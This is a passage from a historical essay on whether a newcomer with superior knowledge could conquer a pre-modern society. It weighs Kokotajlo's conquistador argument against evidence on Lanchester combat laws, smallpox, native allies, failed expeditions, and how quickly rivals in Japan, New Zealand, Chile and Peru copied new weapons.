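
Gunpowder could have a much greater effect, but it is of little use without a gun. Chinese writers mentioned explosive mixtures in the ninth century, while the oldest surviving guns date from the late thirteenth. A newcomer who already knew about guns could skip most of those four centuries. The hardest parts would be getting enough pure saltpetre and making barrels that did not burst, and a failure at either might kill the newcomer or a founder. Cortés's men made powder from local materials in Mexico, but they were used to handling it and already had guns.

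Paper and arithmetic are easier to introduce but would do little to win battles. Cheap paper would help a king who had plenty of scribes, but an alphabet would do more to spread reading. The time-traveller might be too late to introduce an alphabet or place values, since scribes in Ugarit already used an alphabet of thirty signs and the Babylonians already wrote numbers with place values.

There is a stronger case that hygiene would matter militarily. Suppose two kings each start the season with 10,000 men and would normally lose 15 per cent of them to disease. If clean camps halve the losses on one side, that side fights with 9,250 men against 8,500, an advantage of about 9 per cent. In the contest formula, this advantage raises that side's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent at m = 1, and to 70 per cent at m = 10.

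The newcomer could show that cleanliness prevents deaths by keeping one camp clean and leaving another as it was. With five hundred men in each, about 38 would die in the clean camp and 75 in the other, a difference a commander could notice without statistics. But camp diseases come in outbreaks, and if one struck the clean camp first, the newcomer might not get a second chance.

### Which knowledge fits in one head

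An invention is easier to rebuild from memory when local craftsmen already know how to make its parts. Craftsmen could have made the parts of a crossbow in 1300 BC, and a rifle bullet with a hollow base in 1700. Thwaites's toaster was much harder to rebuild because he needed a new industry for nearly every material.

The speed of testing matters about as much. A person with a faulty crossbow trigger can adjust it and try again dozens of times in a day, but a crew that takes three days over each smelt gets only about a hundred attempts a year. Hygiene takes even longer to test, since a season's deaths amount to one result. A newcomer can make up for a poor memory with quick tests, as Galileo did with his lenses, but when tests are slow they have to remember the method almost exactly or have practised it before leaving.

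Kokotajlo's argument still mostly holds, since the crossbow would probably give the slight lead it requires. But the inventions with the largest effects on war tend to take the longest to rebuild. A newcomer who arrived at thirty and spent five and a half years on iron and another ten on guns would be in their mid-forties before the main campaigns began, and few people in the Bronze Age could count on a healthy old age.

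Grace's doubts hold for bicycles and anything else that needs precise parts. They are weaker for older methods, because Sauder and Williams showed that people can recover a lost skill without the society that once taught it. Her argument is therefore mainly about delay, which is still a serious problem for a lone conqueror with one lifetime, but less so for a dynasty or a school.

This evidence most strongly supports the view that newcomers affect the balance of power through a ruler. Even a modest batch of iron spears takes a hundred people working for a year, and the crossbow needs a foundry. López had thousands of workers because Cortés had allies, and López himself had little of the power. After the war he sued Cortés over payment for the ships, and the Gilcrease Museum in Oklahoma has the papers.

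## What the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred men and no local allies. By 1520 he had enough allies to lend López thousands of workers. Kokotajlo treats his victory, and two others like it, as evidence that a small force can defeat a much larger society with only a modest advantage. Critics have replied that the advantage was enormous, that disease was the main cause of the victories, or that the Spaniards had joined a war between other peoples. Some similar expeditions failed, which affects how much we can conclude from the successes.

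### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

In his 2020 essay, Kokotajlo compared three commanders. The table gives his figures, which he took from Wikipedia. He gave no number for the Inca population.

| Commander | Force at the start | Opponent | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses, a few cannon | Aztec empire, several million people | 1519–1521 | Capture of the capital, Tenochtitlan |
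| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men | Inca empire, perhaps ten million people | 1532–1572 | Spanish rule over Peru |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men, with ships | States around the Indian Ocean | 1506–1513 | A chain of fortified ports |

Cortés marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others, and took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan. His expedition was illegal, so in 1520 a larger Spanish force came to arrest him. He defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. The city's people then drove him out with heavy losses, and he came back the next year to besiege it with a huge allied army.

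Pizarro reached Peru as a civil war was ending. He persuaded the winner, Atahualpa, to meet him, then took him captive and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but could not retake the city of Cuzco.

Albuquerque had a different aim, which was to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding its main harbours. The Portuguese left the large inland states alone. Some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

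Kokotajlo thought three such victories, by men from one small region within a few decades, were too many to put down to luck or genius. He agreed that technology mattered but did not think it was enough. He asked readers to imagine Cortés giving all his equipment to five hundred local warriors, training them to use it expertly and going home. Kokotajlo doubted they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

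He guessed that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. The people they attacked had no comparable experience.

The example of the five hundred warriors is less convincing if they come from Tlaxcala, a state that already had tens of thousands of soldiers and was an old enemy of the Aztecs. With horses and steel swords, Tlaxcala might have beaten Tenochtitlan without Cortés. The equipment would then have decided the war by strengthening a local power, as guns may have done for Kamehameha in Hawaii.

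### What historians would correct

Most of Kokotajlo's figures are close to those historians use, but several corrections weaken his case. Bernal Díaz, who marched with Cortés, counted 508 soldiers, about a hundred sailors and sixteen horses. The governor of Cuba later sent perhaps nine hundred men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés gained more Spaniards from this force than he had brought with him. Ships with more men, horses and powder also kept arriving on the coast, so he was never as cut off from supplies as Kokotajlo suggested.

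Pizarro had 168 men, 62 of them with horses, when he captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. The Spaniards had only a few guns and did most of the killing with swords and lances, although Kokotajlo described a volley of gunfire. They killed thousands of people in an enclosed square and apparently lost nobody. Most of the dead were attendants with few or no weapons, while Atahualpa's army of perhaps forty thousand or more waited outside the town. Another 150 or so Spaniards joined Pizarro within months.

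Kokotajlo's account of Albuquerque needs the most correction. He wrote that Albuquerque completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque's attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515, after abandoning his first attempt in 1508. In 1510 he took part in a disastrous attack on Calicut, captured Goa, lost it within months and captured it again. He did take Malacca in 1511 with about twelve hundred men. Kokotajlo argued that there was no other Indian Ocean that the Portuguese could have failed to conquer, but several of their attacks in the Indian Ocean failed.

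Kokotajlo had only Cortés and Pizarro in mind when he predicted that the same period would offer a third example, and he found Albuquerque on the morning he began writing. That is better than choosing three favourites from memory, but he was still looking for successful conquerors, so he was likely to find successes rather than failures.

### Why numbers matter so much

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for battle that help show the disadvantage a small force faces. They predict a definite winner, rather than giving each side a chance of winning as the contest formula does.

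MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, starts with two armies of R red and G green soldiers who can all aim at any enemy. Each red soldier disables r enemies in a given time, and each green soldier disables g. The armies therefore shrink at these rates:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result gives

rR² − gG² = constant

An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the army with the greater strength at the start wins. Numbers are squared because a bigger army fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many soldiers, but each green soldier is three times as effective. Red still wins, because two squared is more than three, and it has half its army left at the end. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008)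 states that soldiers must be four times as effective to hold off an army twice as large.

This square law suits rifles better than swords. A swordsman can attack only the people within reach, so most of a large army has to wait behind the front line. If a battle is a series of duels, rR − gG stays constant, and an army's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its number of soldiers, not by the square of that number. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) links this linear law to ancient conditions, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also applies it to ancient combat without firearms. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains, a few extra soldiers easily make up for poor fighting skill under the square law but not under the linear one.

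If 500 men face 50,000, each of the 500 must be 100 times as effective as an enemy soldier to match them under the linear law, and 10,000 times as effective under the square law. No sword or horse makes a man 10,000 times as effective, so a small force that lets a large army surround it with archers and slingers would probably be killed.

A small force can improve those odds by fighting the enemy one part at a time. MacKay shows that, under the square law, splitting an army into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by N. If the fifty thousand arrive in a hundred successive groups of five hundred, the small force needs to be only 100 times as effective, as under the linear law. Diplomacy that keeps two enemies from joining forces has a similar effect.

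A small force also benefits if the enemy gives up early. Most armies retreat or surrender long before everyone is dead, and *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* allows for such breaking points. Suppose the large army goes home after losing 5 per cent of its men, or 2,500, while the small one keeps fighting until it has lost half, or 250. Under the linear law, the small force then needs to kill only ten enemies for each man it loses. People who have never seen a cavalry charge may well give up early, though the effect wears off.

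According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies at the siege of 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so he was no longer outnumbered by anywhere near 100 to 1. The table shows how much more effective his soldiers had to be, on average, to match the defenders.

| Cortés's side | Defenders | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Spaniards alone | 80,000 | 80 times | 6,400 times |
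| 1,000 Spaniards alone | 300,000 | 300 times | 90,000 times |
| Spaniards and 80,000 allies | 300,000 | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| Spaniards and 80,000 allies | 80,000 | About equal | About equal |
| Spaniards and 200,000 allies | 80,000 | No advantage needed | No advantage needed |

The totals come from participants and chroniclers who were guessing and had reasons to exaggerate, and many of the allies carried supplies or filled in canals. Still, most believable figures put the two sides near parity. With the sides that close, López's thirteen ships and the Spaniards' cannon could make a real difference, as a 20 per cent gain can between equal kings.

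Before that, Spanish weapons kept Cortés alive long enough to find allies and gave those allies a reason to join him. While reading further about the campaign, Kokotajlo reckoned that Cortés's original force had won seven battles against armies between five and fifty times its size. He also thought that a local state such as Tlaxcala, which fought Cortés before joining him, could have destroyed him if it had kept attacking for several days.

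### Whether disease decided the wars

The main criticism of the essay, made by Matthew Barnett on LessWrong, was that it said very little about smallpox, although several well-known histories treat disease as the main reason for the European conquest of the Americas. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to Old World diseases, until the nineteenth century.

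Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque at all. He added that even if an epidemic had made the American empires 90 per cent weaker, they would still have been about a thousand times as large as the forces that beat them, instead of ten thousand times.

Barnett objected to this arithmetic because a country that has lost nine-tenths of its people has also lost much of its chain of command, so its power might fall by far more than 90 per cent. He could imagine an Inca expedition capturing Madrid if 90 per cent of the Spaniards had died. Kokotajlo could not, because he thought the Incas would have lacked the necessary technology and experience. He also predicted that historians would find few cases of small bands seizing kingdoms after the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people.

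Most Spanish soldiers in America had survived smallpox as children, so they stayed healthy while people around them died. The Black Death is a poor comparison because outsiders caught it too.

The criticism persuaded Kokotajlo to qualify his conclusion, saying it held at least in times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long histories of the conquests, he withdrew the qualification and said his original claims had been correct.

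The dates support Kokotajlo's argument about Mexico. Smallpox came with Narváez's expedition in 1520 and reached the capital that autumn, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, taken Moctezuma hostage and fled the city. Kokotajlo also noted that the disease killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. If each side had 100,000 warriors and lost 30 per cent, the ratio between them would not change, and a thousand Spaniards would still make up less than 2 per cent of their own side.

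But the deaths of particular leaders may have mattered more than the total number of deaths. Smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, after he had ruled for about eighty days. It also killed one of the leading lords of Tlaxcala, and Cortés confirmed the lord's young son as successor. People in several other towns asked Cortés to decide who should rule next. The epidemic hurt both sides in battle, but it gave Cortés political influence he would not otherwise have had.

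In Peru the case for disease is stronger, because the epidemic came first and probably led to the civil war, though some historians doubt that it was smallpox. Kokotajlo answered, correctly, that civil wars were common anyway, but an expedition cannot arrange to land just as one is ending.

Disease mattered most after the fighting. The native population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 or 90 per cent over the next century, while Spanish settlers kept arriving. Kokotajlo allowed that disease might explain how the Spaniards later dominated their own allies. Takeover means lasting control, and Cortés's side might not have kept the country without smallpox, even if it could have won the siege.

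### Whose war it was

The historian Matthew Restall thinks the usual story credits Cortés with other people's victory. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, published by Oxford University Press, he wrote that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the besiegers. With about a thousand Spaniards at the end, that implies over a hundred thousand attackers, which fits all but the low end of Kokotajlo's range. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the defenders, and had recently been Aztec subjects.

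The allies also came and went as they chose. At the end of June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them at the main temple, and tens of thousands of allies went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were starving and had retreated to one district of the island. Cortés evidently could not make the allies stay after a defeat, so calling them his army is misleading.

The archaeologist David Carballo wrote in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. He explained that allies such as the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain was beginning to impose, because a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed the people it defeated and did not try to run their politics or religion.

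Both sides left biased records. A Tlaxcalan picture history shows two native warriors holding up a wounded Cortés while two more defend him. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, Cortés left this rescue out of his own account. But the Tlaxcalans were petitioning Spain for privileges and had reasons to stress their loyalty. Carballo describes another Tlaxcalan picture, in which local people give Cortés turkeys. Other sources report fighting in that encounter, and a painted map by the Tlaxcalans' Otomi neighbours shows Spanish horsemen beheading people.

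Restall's view is not especially controversial. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summed up the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), the Times Higher Education reviewer complained that earlier historians had already dissected much of what Restall attacked, and that he sometimes set up straw men.

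Kokotajlo can accept nearly all of this, since he sees conquest as largely diplomatic. His essay also asks why no ambitious local ruler played the quarrelling Spaniards against one another and came out on top. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they had done so. Their great enemy was gone, and they kept some self-government for the rest of the century. Restall, writing for Oxford University Press, thinks Tlaxcala and the city of Tetzcoco were then in the best position to dominate the region. Spanish-led campaigns in and around the old empire continued for another 26 years.

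It is hard to say when Cortés's side took over, or even who was on it. He clearly changed the balance of power within two years, but lasting Spanish control took decades and needed settlers and officials sent by the king.

### How large the lead was

Kokotajlo wrote that the Spaniards' technology was better but not hugely better. Devereaux disagrees. In a 2021 essay on ACOUP, he wrote that Native American armies were thousands of years behind European and Asian ones in military technology, though Native Americans were often not behind in other fields. He thought any one of germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships or dense, disciplined formations would have given the invaders an advantage that was likely to be overwhelming.

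Guns were less decisive than ships and technologies that were already very old. Devereaux thought a Roman legion or a Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean.

Kokotajlo answered a similar objection by distinguishing between an advantage judged by equipment and one judged by results in battle. Both armies were mainly men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and the Spaniards had nothing like a machine gun. From the equipment alone, he would have expected the Spaniards to beat perhaps ten times their number, but he agreed that the results showed a far larger advantage. He also noted that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

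Much of this dispute is about what "small" means, but the answer matters for a time traveller. If a lead that looks small can have huge effects, a newcomer with a slightly better weapon has some hope. But if the Spanish lead was really thousands of years, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are poor evidence about slight leads. Devereaux has the stronger argument on this point, because the Aztecs had no horses or iron and no experience of either.

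Albuquerque's campaigns are a fairer test, since his enemies had gunpowder, steel and the same diseases. Barnett did not find his success very surprising, because he took trading ports and did not conquer civilisations. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. One reader thought ships explained more than Kokotajlo allowed. Merchants in the Indian Ocean sailed out with the monsoon winds for half the year and back for the other half, so a strong fleet could predict when trade would pass. Kokotajlo had already granted that ships were important, but pointed out that Albuquerque also won many fights on land.

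Another reader suggested Robert Clive, who won the battle of Plassey for the British East India Company in 1757. Clive had about three thousand men against perhaps fifty thousand, and both armies had muskets and cannon. He won mainly because he had persuaded Mir Jafar, an enemy commander, to change sides. In 1765, after another war, the company gained the right to tax Bengal, which had well over ten million people. Bengal is probably better evidence than Mexico that a small force can win a large country without a wide technological lead. But Clive worked for a rich company with its own army, and a British naval squadron had helped him recapture Calcutta a few months before Plassey.

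### Expeditions that failed

The conquistadors had more failures than Kokotajlo suggested when he claimed that they did not have many for each success. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatan with about 110 men, and Maya warriors killed more than fifty of them. The conquest of northern Yucatan later took the Montejo family about twenty years, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In 1510 Francisco de Almeida, Albuquerque's predecessor in India, stopped near the Cape of Good Hope on his way home. Khoikhoi herders with stones and wooden spears killed him and about sixty of his men.

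Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, tried again in Florida in 1528. He marched inland with about three hundred men and forty horses, found little food and no gold, and lost touch with his ships. His men melted down their stirrups and spurs to make nails and tools, built five boats, and set out along the coast for Mexico. Storms wrecked most of the boats, and Narváez drifted out to sea. Only four of the three hundred are known to have returned.

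Hernando de Soto makes a better comparison because he had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with over six hundred men and more than two hundred horses, about four times Pizarro's force. Like Pizarro, he seized local rulers. He used them to get food and porters, but no chief ruled enough people for his capture to give de Soto control of a large country. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico the next year.

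De Soto's failure weakens the claim that experience was the missing factor, since few Europeans had more of it. It suggests that conquest depended heavily on what there was to capture. The Inca empire had storehouses, roads and millions of people who were used to obeying one man, so whoever held him captive could use all of these for a while. A time traveller should therefore prefer a strong kingdom to scattered villages, although a strong king could also get rid of him more easily.

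Kokotajlo later guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for every success, and stressed that the two largest American empires had both fallen to the first serious attempt. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, both empires would fall to the first attempt about one time in nine, which is unlikely but not absurd. The empires may also have been easier targets than Florida.

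### When conquest spreads like an epidemic

Kokotajlo once wanted to express an advantage as a multiplier, meaning how many times stronger a force proves than it looks on paper. He would have expected the conquistadors to beat ten times their number, but they brought down empires ten thousand times their size, so their multiplier would have been about a thousand.

The commenter who compared conquest to an epidemic thought this was the wrong measure. The richest people are good enough to stay at the top of a business that can keep growing until it reaches the limits of its market, but they are not a million times cleverer, luckier or more hard-working than average. The commenter expected that they would be roughly a thousand times richer if the world were a thousand times bigger. Similarly, Cortés may have won a large empire mainly because there was one to win, once his advantage was big enough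 for each success to gain him more allies than he lost. Kokotajlo agreed and gave up the multiplier.

The size of the advantage still affects how many victories a conqueror needs. Cortés's side grew two hundredfold, from about five hundred to a hundred thousand. Growing that much takes eight victories if each doubles the force, about thirteen if each adds half, and 56 if each adds a tenth. If each victory shrinks the force, it never reaches that size.

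So above the threshold a larger advantage mostly saves time, as the commenter suggested, but it also means fewer battles and so fewer chances to lose. A conqueror with a 90 per cent chance of winning each battle has a 43 per cent chance of winning eight in a row, about a 25 per cent chance of winning thirteen, and less than a one in three hundred chance of winning 56. A bare advantage is therefore much worse than a comfortable one, even if both are above the threshold.

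The real campaign was also less regular than the model. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés after fighting him to a near draw, and stayed with him in 1520 after his worst defeat, because they still wanted to bring down Tenochtitlan. Local quarrels may have done as much as his victories to keep him above the threshold.

### One person instead of five hundred

The comparison with epidemics suggests that a lone newcomer is much more likely to fail than a group. In one of the simplest models, each patient infects R others on average, and an outbreak that begins with n patients dies out by chance with probability (1/R)ⁿ. If R is 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one patient dies out two times in three, while one that starts with ten patients does so less than 2 per cent of the time. The model treats patients as independent, but the members of an expedition share risks, so it would overstate the chances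 of a force of five hundred soldiers. Even so, an expedition can recover from heavy losses, as Cortés's did after he lost most of his men in 1520, while a lone newcomer's death would end the attempt.

Ships and horses also let a small force choose when to fight. Albuquerque could withdraw from Goa to his ships and come back six months later with more men. Cortés and Pizarro also claimed to speak for a great king overseas. Kokotajlo noted that this may have been crucial in getting them a respectful hearing. People would assume that a lone stranger who made the same claim was lying.

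A shipwreck provides something close to a test of this. In 1511, eight years before Cortés arrived, a Spanish ship sank in the Caribbean, and fifteen or so survivors drifted to Yucatan in a boat. They came from the same society as the conquistadors and had some of the same knowledge, but no horses, cannon or reinforcements. Maya lords killed several of them, and others died of disease or overwork. By 1519 only two were left. Gerónimo de Aguilar was a slave. Gonzalo Guerrero had married into a Maya family and, by Spanish accounts, led warriors for the lord of Chetumal.

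Neither man gained power over a kingdom, but both became useful to someone more powerful. Guerrero reportedly helped his lord fight later Spanish expeditions. Cortés ransomed Aguilar, who translated from Spanish into Maya, and an enslaved woman called Malintzin then translated from Maya into the Aztecs' language. She soon learned Spanish and became one of the most important people in the campaign. Without those two interpreters, Cortés could hardly have conducted the diplomacy that Kokotajlo admires.

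The best case for a lone adventurer is Aleixo Garcia, a Portuguese sailor who survived a shipwreck on the coast of Brazil in 1516. Around 1524 he crossed the continent with a few other Europeans and perhaps two thousand Guaraní warriors, and raided the edge of the Inca empire about eight years before Pizarro reached Atahualpa. The Guaraní had raided that frontier before, so it is unclear how much he was leading them. The raiders took some silver before the Incas drove them off, and local people killed Garcia on the way back.

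A newcomer to the Bronze Age would also lack most of the advantages that Devereaux lists. The Hittites had horses, metal weapons and drilled soldiers, and they had lived with livestock and crowded towns for thousands of years. They might still be vulnerable to a modern visitor's germs, but those would kill the newcomer's allies as well as enemies. Cortés arrived with a technological lead, whereas the newcomer would have to create one after arriving.

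## How soon rivals copy a new weapon

Rivals defeated by a new weapon have a reason to copy it. Copying time is how long rivals need to obtain and use a new technology after they first encounter it. A technological lead can give one side lasting dominance only if that side wins before the copying time runs out and before its rivals learn to counter the weapon without owning it.

The lead only has to last until the newcomer's patron, a king, has absorbed enough of his neighbours to beat the rest with equal weapons. If he won one victory a year and each doubled his force, he would need about eight years before rivals copied the weapon to grow as much as Cortés's side did. If each victory increased his force by only half, he would need about thirteen.

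Rivals can take very different lengths of time to buy a new weapon, learn to fight against it and learn to make it. A chief with something to trade might buy a musket in an afternoon and learn within a few years to dig trenches against muskets, but never be able to make one.

### Guns in Japan

On 23 September 1543 a ship carrying Portuguese traders reached Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu, where they sold two matchlock guns to its young lord, Tokitaka. The main account is the *Teppōki*, which a Zen monk wrote for Tokitaka's son in 1606. Some historians distrust it because it was written so late, but Tsumura (2024) argued in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day* that the monk must have used a record from 1543. The monk gave both the date and the day's place in the traditional sixty-day cycle, and the two match in no other year of that century.

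Tokitaka told a swordsmith named Yaita Kinbei to copy the guns. Yaita could make the barrel but not close its end, because the Portuguese had used a screw there. According to the Nippon Foundation, Japanese smiths did not know how to make screws. Foreigners who came the next year taught him. Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT) repeats a legend that he married his daughter to one of the traders to get the secret. According to the history website Samurai Archives, several tens of guns followed in a little over a year.

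Yaita's trouble with the screw fits Grace's argument about tool dependence, but he needed only one lesson to solve the problem. He was already an expert metalworker and had two finished guns to study.

Tokitaka's lead did not last, and he remained a minor lord. He gave one gun to a priest from Negoro, a temple south of Osaka, and a merchant from the port of Sakai came to the island to learn gunmaking. Negoro, Sakai and the village of Kunitomo soon had their own gunsmiths. According to Go Central Japan's *Samurai History of Central Japan*, more than five hundred craftsmen worked in Kunitomo around 1600.

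It is harder to say how quickly guns became common. The Portuguese adventurer Fernão Mendes Pinto claimed that Japan had more than 300,000 by 1556. If there were about thirty in 1545, the number would have had to double every ten months. Tsumura thinks Pinto clearly made up much of his book. By one estimate, the army that invaded Korea in 1592 included about forty thousand gunners. To reach that number, the original thirty guns would have had to double only every four or five years, which is much easier to believe.

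The most famous victory for guns came at Nagashino in 1575, thirty-two years after the Portuguese landed in Japan. *Oda Nobunaga, Guns, and Early Modern Warfare in Japan* (Varley, 2007) gives the standard version. In this version, Nobunaga, the lord who began the unification of Japan, placed three thousand gunners behind wooden palisades and had them fire in turn, in three ranks of a thousand, destroying the Takeda family's cavalry. Many historians now doubt the three ranks, and the number of guns differs between copies of the main chronicle, with some giving three thousand and others one thousand.

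The Takeda had also copied the gun. A chronicle reports that they sent three hundred gunners to one castle in 1555. But Nobunaga probably had more guns and powder, and he and his ally Tokugawa Ieyasu had perhaps twice as many men. Varley describes the historian Stephen Morillo's argument that strong government came before guns in Japan, because only a well-run domain could pay for them and train large units to use them. On this view, once every lord had some guns, they widened the gap between rich lords and poor ones.

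Counting from 1543 may also make the Japanese look quicker to adopt guns than they were. Varley notes that a visiting official from the Ryukyu Islands startled people in Kyoto by firing a gun in 1466, and that, according to one chronicle, a monk gave a gun to a lord in 1510. These early guns never became common, probably because they were not good enough to be worth the trouble. So a newcomer who shows off a poor first version might escape notice for a while.

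### Muskets among the Māori

The Māori of New Zealand did not work metal, whereas Japan had thousands of smiths. The Ngāpuhi, a people of the far north, got muskets first because ships called there. In 1807 or 1808 they took a few into battle, but Ngāti Whātua warriors ambushed them on a beach and defeated them. At least 150 of the five hundred Ngāpuhi died.

One of the survivors, Hongi Hika, later became their main war leader. In 1820 he sailed to England, where he met George IV and received many presents. On the way home he stopped in Sydney and, by the usual account, exchanged most of them for about three hundred muskets. In September 1821 he led some two thousand men south, perhaps half of them with muskets, against people who had hardly any. Over the next few years his expeditions killed thousands.

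Hongi's rivals could not make muskets, but traders sold them to anyone with flax, pigs or potatoes to offer. A musket might cost a tonne of scraped flax, so whole communities moved to the swamps to produce it. Hongi died of a bullet wound in 1828. By the early 1830s most large tribes had muskets and had rebuilt their forts with trenches and banks that stopped bullets. In 1832 the Ngāpuhi took small cannon to Tauranga, on the east coast, but still failed to capture the main forts there.

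Hongi's lead had lasted about ten years. That would have been long enough for a conqueror who doubled his force with every victory, but Hongi fought mainly for revenge and captives and then went home. The people he beat paid him no taxes and gave him few soldiers, so his force did not keep growing as he won.

A conquest could last when the victims had no time to buy guns. In 1835 two Māori tribes with muskets sailed to the Chatham Islands, about eight hundred kilometres to the east. The Moriori, who lived there, had given up warfare long before. The invaders killed about three hundred of them, enslaved the rest and kept the land.

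The Ngāpuhi were fortunate to keep their lead in muskets for a decade. In Hawaii, both sides had cannon and foreign gunners within about a year of Kamehameha's first major victory using them.

### Horses in Chile and Peru

In 1550 the Spaniards began to settle the lands of the Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile. The Mapuche had no horses, iron or guns, but within about three years they learned to beat people who had them. In December 1553 Lautaro, a young man who had worked as a groom for the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, led an attack that killed Valdivia and all of his fifty or so horsemen. By Spanish accounts, Lautaro sent in one fresh group after another until the horses were exhausted. Under Lanchester's square law, attacking in successive groups wastes numbers, but the law does not account for the horses' exhaustion.

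Learning to ride took longer. The Mapuche captured horses and bred them on good pasture, and by about 1585 they had cavalry of their own. In 1598 they surprised and killed another governor. Within six years the Spaniards had lost or abandoned all seven of their towns south of the Biobío river. In 1641 they accepted the river as a border, and the Mapuche remained independent until Chile conquered them in the 1880s.

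The Incas adapted about as fast as Lautaro had. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in 1532, and by 1536 Manco Inca's men were digging pits for the horses, flooding fields to bog them down and throwing weighted cords round their legs. They also trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges and rolled boulders down on them. Manco learned to ride, and he made Spanish prisoners prepare powder for captured guns.

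Later Inca forces won their best victories in gorges or behind strong defences. When one of Manco's generals attacked Lima across flat ground in 1536, Spanish horsemen killed him and scattered his army. This counts against the claim, made by a commenter on Kokotajlo's essay, that later Inca forces won more open battles because they had got used to horses. The commenter suggested, more convincingly, that the Incas, used to winning open battles, fought as an empire when they should have fought like a rebellious province.

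Manco's methods might have destroyed Pizarro's force in 1532, when it had 168 men. By 1536 the Spaniards had ports, reinforcements and many native allies. Manco's soldiers, who were mostly farmers, also had to go home to plant. The Mapuche had more time because they had no emperor for the Spaniards to seize and no capital whose loss would end the war, and one group could go on fighting after another made peace.

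### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into Edo Bay (now Tokyo Bay) and demanded that Japan open its ports. Many Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks much like Tokitaka's. Yet nobody conquered Japan, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that the technological gap was any smaller when Perry reached Japan in 1853 than it had been in Mexico or Peru. The commenter thought the Japanese did better because they knew what they were dealing with. They had followed events abroad through the few Dutch and Chinese visitors allowed into Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned them that Perry was coming. The commenter also guessed correctly that Japan's ruler had not gone near Perry, unlike the emperors whom Cortés and Pizarro captured, but thought that Japanese unity or American restraint might have mattered more.

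American restraint probably mattered a great deal, since Perry wanted ports and trade and had no orders to conquer anyone. The case for unity is weaker. The shogun's government fell in 1868 after rival lords went to war with it, contrary to the commenter's claim that Japan had modernised without a change of regime.

In Japan, the shogun's government and its enemies armed themselves as fast as they could. The government ordered 30,000 modern rifles in 1866 and 40,000 more the next year, and its enemies bought theirs through foreign merchants in Nagasaki. Large-scale buying therefore began about thirteen years after Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. The army did not adopt a Japanese-made service rifle until 1880, twenty-seven years after his arrival.

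China had met the same powers earlier than Japan and changed much less. A common theory of international relations expects states to imitate easily whatever makes their rivals strong. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) explains the difference between Japan and China partly by a state needing leaders who are willing to adopt foreign methods and an elite that holds together. Japan's elite held together only after the civil war, when the winners had removed most of the people who might have stopped them. Buying the right equipment was not enough for China, which had German battleships but still lost to Japan in 1894 and 1895.

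### Why copying times differ

The table gives rough dates for each case. Most are approximate because nobody recorded when a weapon became common.

| Rivals and weapon | First serious meeting | Learned to fight against it | Had it in quantity | Made it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese lords, matchlocks | 1543 | 1570s, with stone castles | 1550s to 1570s | 1544 |
| Hongi's rivals, muskets | 1821 | By about 1830 | Early 1830s | Never |
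| Mapuche, horses | 1550 | 1553 | 1580s | Bred their own by the 1580s |
| Incas, horses | 1532 | 1536 | Never | Never |
| Japan, modern rifles | 1853 | Little tested | Late 1860s | 1880 |

In Chile and Peru, people learned to fight against horses long before they had many of their own, if they ever did. A time-traveller who worries only about spies could therefore miss the greater danger, that an enemy general who survives one battle learns how to counter the new weapon.

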